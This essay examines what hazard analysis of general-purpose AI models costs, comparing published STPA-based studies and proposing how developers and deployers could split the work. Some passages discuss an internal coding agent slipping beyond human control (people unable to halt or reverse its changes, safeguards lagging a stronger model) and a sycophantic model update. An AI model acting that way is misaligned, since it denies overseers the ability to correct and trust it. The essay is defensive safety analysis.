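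Good links could save substantial review time. Suppose an analysis has 200 loss scenarios, 60 of which depend on the model's behaviour, and a reviewer needs three minutes per scenario. Good links would let the reviewer find and check those 60 in three hours instead of reading all 200 in ten. Over 51 releases, this would save 357 hours, and it would make a four-hour check realistic. But Mylius does not report the hours for any update, and his worked example follows only one loss and one hazard.

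The links help only after somebody has discovered that an entry is wrong. Until then, a well-organised safety case looks as convincing with old evidence as with new. An outdated analysis can therefore be worse than none, because a manager who sees a complete set of claims is less likely to ask for more testing, while a team without an analysis knows that it has not looked for hazards.

A company can reduce this danger by recording which version of the model each piece of evidence came from. Evidence about the model's behaviour then expires when a new version is released, and engineers rerun the tests to replace it. Computers can run many of these tests overnight, which leaves the engineers' four hours for the results and for changes that no test covers. The company could also repeat the full analysis once a year so that analysts can look for scenarios that the weekly checks leave out. In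 the example, that would raise the total from 604 to 804 hours, still less than 8% of the time needed to repeat the full analysis every week.

The checks need to be more reliable if the company would be slow to notice a mistake or unable to undo it. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o within days and restored the old version about a day later. A carmaker might take longer to notice a fault. In the earlier example, a dangerous billboard scene occurred once in ten million kilometres, so ten thousand cars that each drive 40 kilometres a day would take 25 days on average to encounter one. By then the carmaker would have released three more versions of the detector, and its engineers would first have to find out which of them still had the fault.

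## Can a general-purpose model be analysed at an acceptable cost?

The developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, cannot know everything its customers will do with it, whereas a carmaker knows what its braking detector is for. A bank may use the model to answer customers' questions, a hospital to summarise patients' notes, and a software company to write and run code. The developer may hear of some uses only when something goes wrong.

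A complete count of contexts is impossible for a general-purpose model. Analysts cannot list all the variables that define a context, because they don't know who the users will be or what will depend on the answers. They cannot list all the control actions either, because customers decide which tools to connect. For example, a bank that links the model to its payment system gives it a new command, "transfer money", which was not in the developer's diagram. If a developer offers 20 tools and customers can connect any selection, there are more than a million combinations (2^20), and customers can still add their own tools.

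Analysts therefore can't finish a hazard analysis of all the model's uses, however many hours they have. They can finish one with a narrower scope, and the cost depends largely on how they narrow it.

### Three narrower scopes

| Scope | Covers | Omits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deployment, such as the bank's chatbot | Known users, tools and consequences | Every other deployment | About 45 person-hours on the earlier estimate, again for each deployment |
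| One class of severe loss, such as large-scale loss of life | The routes to that loss that the analysts can think of | Lesser losses, and severe ones that nobody selected | A full control structure, then less work in the later steps |
| The developer's own processes, such as training, testing, internal use and release | Mistakes that could affect every customer | What customers connect to the model and how their staff use it | One large analysis that does not grow with the number of customers |

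In an analysis of one deployment, the model is part of an ordinary system. A bank, for example, knows which accounts its chatbot can see and whether the chatbot can move money. At $150 an hour, an analysis that takes 45 person-hours costs $6,750, which a bank can easily afford. But analysing a thousand deployments separately would take 45,000 person-hours, and the analysts would ask many of the same questions about the model each time.

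Concentrating on one severe loss saves less work than it seems to. Mylius recommends this kind of prioritisation, but points out that the team still needs a detailed control structure, so the savings begin only at the third step of STPA. Suppose an analysis of six losses takes 200 person-hours, of which 60 go into gathering information and drawing the control structure. If the other 140 divide evenly among the losses, analysing one loss would take 60 + 140 ÷ 6, or about 83 person-hours, which is 42% of the time needed for all six.

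Even that may be optimistic, because different losses often result from the same hazards. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, defined six losses for an AI company and concentrated on two: loss of intellectual property and loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. They also listed eight hazards, each of which could cause at least one of those two losses, so dropping the other four losses would not have removed any hazards.

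A developer that analyses its own processes can find mistakes, such as the reward signal that contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update, before they reach any customer. But the developer would not learn from this analysis that doctors at one hospital had stopped reading the original notes because the summaries seemed reliable.

### Four attempts

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) is the oldest of the four published attempts and the only one known to have had inside access. It describes how the team, all of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, analysed Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote program code from written instructions.

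Khlaaf and colleagues tested Codex's abilities before they looked for hazards. This reverses the usual order. Analysts normally start with some knowledge of what a system can do and how it fails, but nobody knew enough about Codex to do that. The tests showed that it could usually keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and that it worked best on tasks that fit into one function or module. A human expert had to interpret and classify its answers, which Khlaaf and colleagues say takes significant effort. A developer would have to add this work to the cost categories in the first section.

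The team then looked for hazards under six headings, including applications, system design, law and economic effects. They rated each hazard by severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and by probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). One hazard was that malicious groups could build weapons or other dangerous systems more easily. They rated this hazard 1E because Codex could write code only for narrow, tightly specified tasks. On the team's scale, 1E is acceptable with management review, 1D is undesirable, and 1C means the company must stop operations and correct the problem immediately.

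A developer could reuse that hazard today, but not its rating. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which models work for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%. The original reason for choosing E no longer applies, whatever the right rating for such a model is.

Khlaaf and colleagues recommend a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law. They published only the more pressing hazards, and their account of the method doesn't give the hours they spent or the size of their own team.

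Mylius had no inside access and took the scenario described earlier, in which an AI company uses a coding agent, from a published paper. He listed six losses and selected one, the loss of intellectual property. He analysed only one of 18 hazards further. His example table lists 15 unsafe control actions for four control actions, and he traced four of the 15 to possible causes, with one loss scenario each.

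Those four unsafe control actions are 27% of the table but probably a much smaller share of the whole analysis. His control actions are numbered up to at least 24. If the numbering has no gaps and the other control actions have as many unsafe versions on average as the four control actions in the table, there are about 90 unsafe control actions, and he followed up about 4% of them. This was enough to demonstrate the method, which was his purpose. He does not say how long it took.

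Carlucci and colleagues studied how an AI company could lose control of a coding agent that it uses internally. By this they mean that people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They also worked from outside, and constructed a typical company from safety frameworks, reports on models, laws and other public material. They set HAZOP aside because it requires well-defined nodes with a clear design intent, and FMEA because it catalogues failures of individual components. Instead they used STPA and two related methods:

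- System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), in which analysts check the description of a planned system for missing or inconsistent responsibilities;
- the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which they look for harm that could result from ordinary variation in how people and software work, even if nothing fails.

The STECA analysis found about 50 points where the published arrangements might be incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the documents name someone who can expand a model's use but nobody who can reduce it. The FRAM analysis found four ways good safeguards could weaken over time, such as a company installing a stronger model while its safeguards are still set for the old one. The STPA analysis identified 22 unsafe control actions for seven control actions. A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, which were condensed into about 30 types.

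The team had worried that public information would not be enough, but this was less of a problem than they expected. They couldn't tell whether the gaps exist inside companies or only in what companies publish. An employee could settle some of these points by asking the right manager one question, so inside access would probably save time as well as improve the result.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, produced a table of prompts for writing loss scenarios. They took a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains AI, and examined how control could be lost at each component. One cause is that the AI processes information much faster than the people supervising it. Analysts of any system with this arrangement can start from the table, as Barrett and colleagues did for an example of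 an intelligence agency monitoring chats with AI agents. The table covers only the operation of such a system, and leaves out groups of interacting agents, AI that changes its own training, and systems with no single controller.

| Attempt | Subject | Inside access | Hours | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf and colleagues | Codex | Yes | Not reported | More pressing hazards published |
| Mylius | Agent used inside an AI company | No | Not reported | 1 of 18 hazards, 4 unsafe control actions |
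| Barrett and colleagues | Simple arrangement with people controlling AI | None described | Not reported | Operation only |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Coding agent used inside an AI company | No | Not reported | 22 unsafe control actions in a simplified diagram |

### A rough price, and a way to find a better one

The counts from Carlucci and colleagues allow a crude estimate of the hours a developer would need to analyse its own processes. Their STPA diagram has three controllers, but their STECA model of the same company has fifteen. If all fifteen had control actions, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios at the same rate as the three, there would be 35 control actions, 110 unsafe control actions and 1,250 loss scenarios. At ten minutes per scenario, an analyst would need 208 hours to write them. In the earlier estimate for one scope, the team's total was about four times the specialist's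 own time, and the same ratio gives about 850 person-hours here.

With some testing of the model's abilities, the total might be 1,000 person-hours, or $150,000. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and it covers only internal use of a coding agent. Covering training and release would add to it.

Mylius proposes that AI companies replace such guesses with a pilot. A company would choose one threat and assign one or two people to it. People who already work in system safety might need a few weeks to learn STPA. The analysts would then question colleagues who know the system, draw the control structure, list unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and compare the results with the risks the company had already identified. The company would track the cost throughout and judge the pilot by the number and severity of the new loss scenarios.

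Suppose two people spend three weeks learning and six weeks on the analysis, and ten colleagues give them three hours each. The pilot takes 240 + 480 + 30 = 750 person-hours and costs $112,500. Almost a third of those hours are training, so the same two people could analyse a second threat in about 510 hours, or less if they can reuse part of the diagram.

The comparison with known risks is the most valuable part of this plan because it would give the company some evidence about the chance of a new finding, one of the most uncertain terms in the break-even formula. If the company published its hours and new findings, it would help its competitors too. Mylius suggests that AI companies also share definitions, system boundaries and ready-made parts of their analyses.

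### Seven weeks in the lead

A developer also has to finish the analysis before the model is out of date. The research organisation Epoch AI compares language models on an index of overall capability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on this index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

This figure describes competition between developers, and one developer's releases may be much further apart. If four companies took turns in the lead, each would release a leading model every 28 weeks, though they could also release updates that never lead the index.

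Still, the median of seven weeks between changes in the lead is a useful measure of the time pressure. One person working full time has 280 hours in that period, so four people would need just over six weeks for the 1,000-hour analysis. Part-time work takes much longer. At the median pace, the lead would change about three times during a five-month pilot like Google's.

A developer can do much of the analysis before the model is ready. It can identify the losses and describe most of the control structure without the finished model, but it can't assign ratings like those for Codex until it has tested what the model can do. If 800 of the 1,000 hours are done early, five people can complete the other 200 in a week. A week's delay could easily cost a large developer more than the $150,000 it spends on the analysis, so it has a reason to leave less work until the end, even if this raises the total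 hours.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar timetable. Signing the code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, signatories carry out lighter evaluations at chosen points during development and a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. They can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and the change-impact check described in the previous section is one way to identify those parts.

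The code's principles state that this work merits "significant investment of time and resources", but give no estimate in hours or euros. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's standard far beyond current industry practice, which suggests that many developers would have to spend more than they do now. CSET also expects developers who sign the code to have less administrative work than those who prove their compliance in another way.

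### Is the price worth paying?

For a large developer, $150,000 is a small sum. If a model costs an assumed $100 million to develop, the analysis adds 0.15%. The developer can also spread the effort across deployments. With a thousand deployments, 1,000 person-hours come to one hour each.

Having more customers also increases the possible loss, because a fault in the model can affect all of them at once. On the earlier break-even assumptions (a 0.3 chance of a new finding and a two-percentage-point reduction in the probability of loss), a $150,000 analysis pays for itself, before the cost of any mitigation, if the possible loss is at least $25 million. That is $25,000 per customer for a developer with a thousand customers, but $5 million per customer for a small developer with five.

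Mylius adds that a company should match the resources it spends on preventing a threat to the threat's severity. But as the test-driving example showed, this principle does not favour hazard analysis over other safety work. His argument about reuse needs testing, and he recommends analysing other threats partly to find out how much of the work carries over.

If few people can do the work, their availability may be a better measure than money. The developer needs specialists from several fields, and the engineers who know the model best are likely to be busiest just before release. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these requirements, but warned that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

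If each analysis takes 1,000 person-hours and a specialist works 1,800 hours a year, ten analyses would take about six specialists a year, and 300 would take about 167. The regulator needs experts as well. The same drafters recommended that the Commission's AI safety unit grow to 100 staff, and described the market for top talent willing to work in government as extremely tight.

Even if the effort is acceptable, the analyses may cover too little. Mylius followed only one of 18 hazards, Barrett and colleagues covered one simple arrangement, and Carlucci and colleagues left most of a company's controllers out of their STPA diagram. The result also depends on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts could draw a different diagram from the same sources and find different hazards.

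A hazard analysis cannot show that a general-purpose model is safe, but it may still be worthwhile, because finding a single serious gap, such as nobody having the authority to reduce a model's use, could be worth far more than the hours it took. The developer of a widely used model can therefore easily justify the effort, as long as managers know what the analysis leaves out. The shortage of specialists is a more serious obstacle, and a good reason not to make every customer analyse the model from the beginning.

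### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

A deployer is a company or public body that puts the model to use, such as the bank or the hospital. Some questions are much cheaper for the developer to answer, and others for the deployer.

| Question about the hospital's summaries | Who should answer it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which data and reward signals shaped the model? | Developer | It has the training records |
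| What changed in the latest version? | Developer | It made the changes |
| How often does the model leave out important facts? | Both | The developer can test many kinds of text, but only the hospital has its own notes |
| Do doctors still read the original notes? | Hospital | It can watch how its staff work |
| Can the model change a prescription? | Hospital | It decides what to connect |

Suppose the developer spends D hours on a shared analysis. Each of n deployers then spends d hours on its own part, instead of the s hours it would need without the developer's help. The totals are:

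with a shared analysis: D + n × d

without one: n × s

Sharing the developer's hazard analysis with deployers saves time overall if n is greater than D ÷ (s − d), where n is the number of deployers, D is the hours the developer spends, and s and d are the hours each deployer needs without and with the shared analysis. If the developer spends 1,000 hours and each deployer needs 45 hours instead of 120, sharing saves time when there are at least 14 deployers.

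| Deployers | Person-hours with a shared analysis | Person-hours without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,225 | 600 |
| 14 | 1,630 | 1,680 |
| 100 | 5,500 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 46,000 | 120,000 |

The developer pays for the shared analysis but the deployers save the time, so the developer may need to recover the cost through its prices. With 100 deployers, it would have to charge each $1,500, and each would save 75 hours, worth $11,250.

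Dividing the work can leave gaps. Carlucci and colleagues describe a loss scenario in which a controller pays less attention because it assumes another controller is dealing with the problem. Similarly, the hospital may assume that the developer has tested medical summaries, while the developer assumes that any hospital will test them itself.

The developer can reduce this risk by publishing the assumptions behind its analysis: which languages and kinds of text it tested, which tools it considered, and what the model should never control. The hospital then checks whether its planned use meets them. If it wants to go beyond them, such as by letting the model change prescriptions, it pays for the extra analysis because it created the new context.

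A developer can also forbid some uses. Khlaaf and colleagues include usage and access policies among the ways to control hazards. If a developer bans connecting the model to medical devices, it has many fewer contexts to analyse, but only if it can detect customers who ignore the ban.

The EU code allows such arrangements. Its safety chapter is for developers of models rather than companies that build systems with them, but developers should still take into account the other software around the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. The chapter's principles also recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees and with companies that modify the model or build on it. This cooperation may involve agreements to share information, but the principles do not specify who should pay.

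A developer may be reluctant to share details that would help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summary figures about their safeguards and show the full data only to a designated auditor. A similar arrangement could help deployers. The auditor could confirm to a hospital, for example, that the developer had tested medical summaries, without revealing the details.

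Even 45 hours may be too much for a small deployer, such as a clinic that wants a chatbot to answer questions about appointments. For common uses, the developer could publish a finished analysis that clinics adapt. If the template takes 100 hours to write and each clinic needs five hours to adapt it, the developer and 200 clinics spend 1,100 person-hours in total, instead of 9,000 on separate analyses. Each clinic has to use its five hours to look for differences between its own use and the one the template covers. For example, a template for a chatbot that only answers questions would not cover the risk of cancelling the wrong appointment, which arises if the clinic also lets the chatbot cancel appointments.
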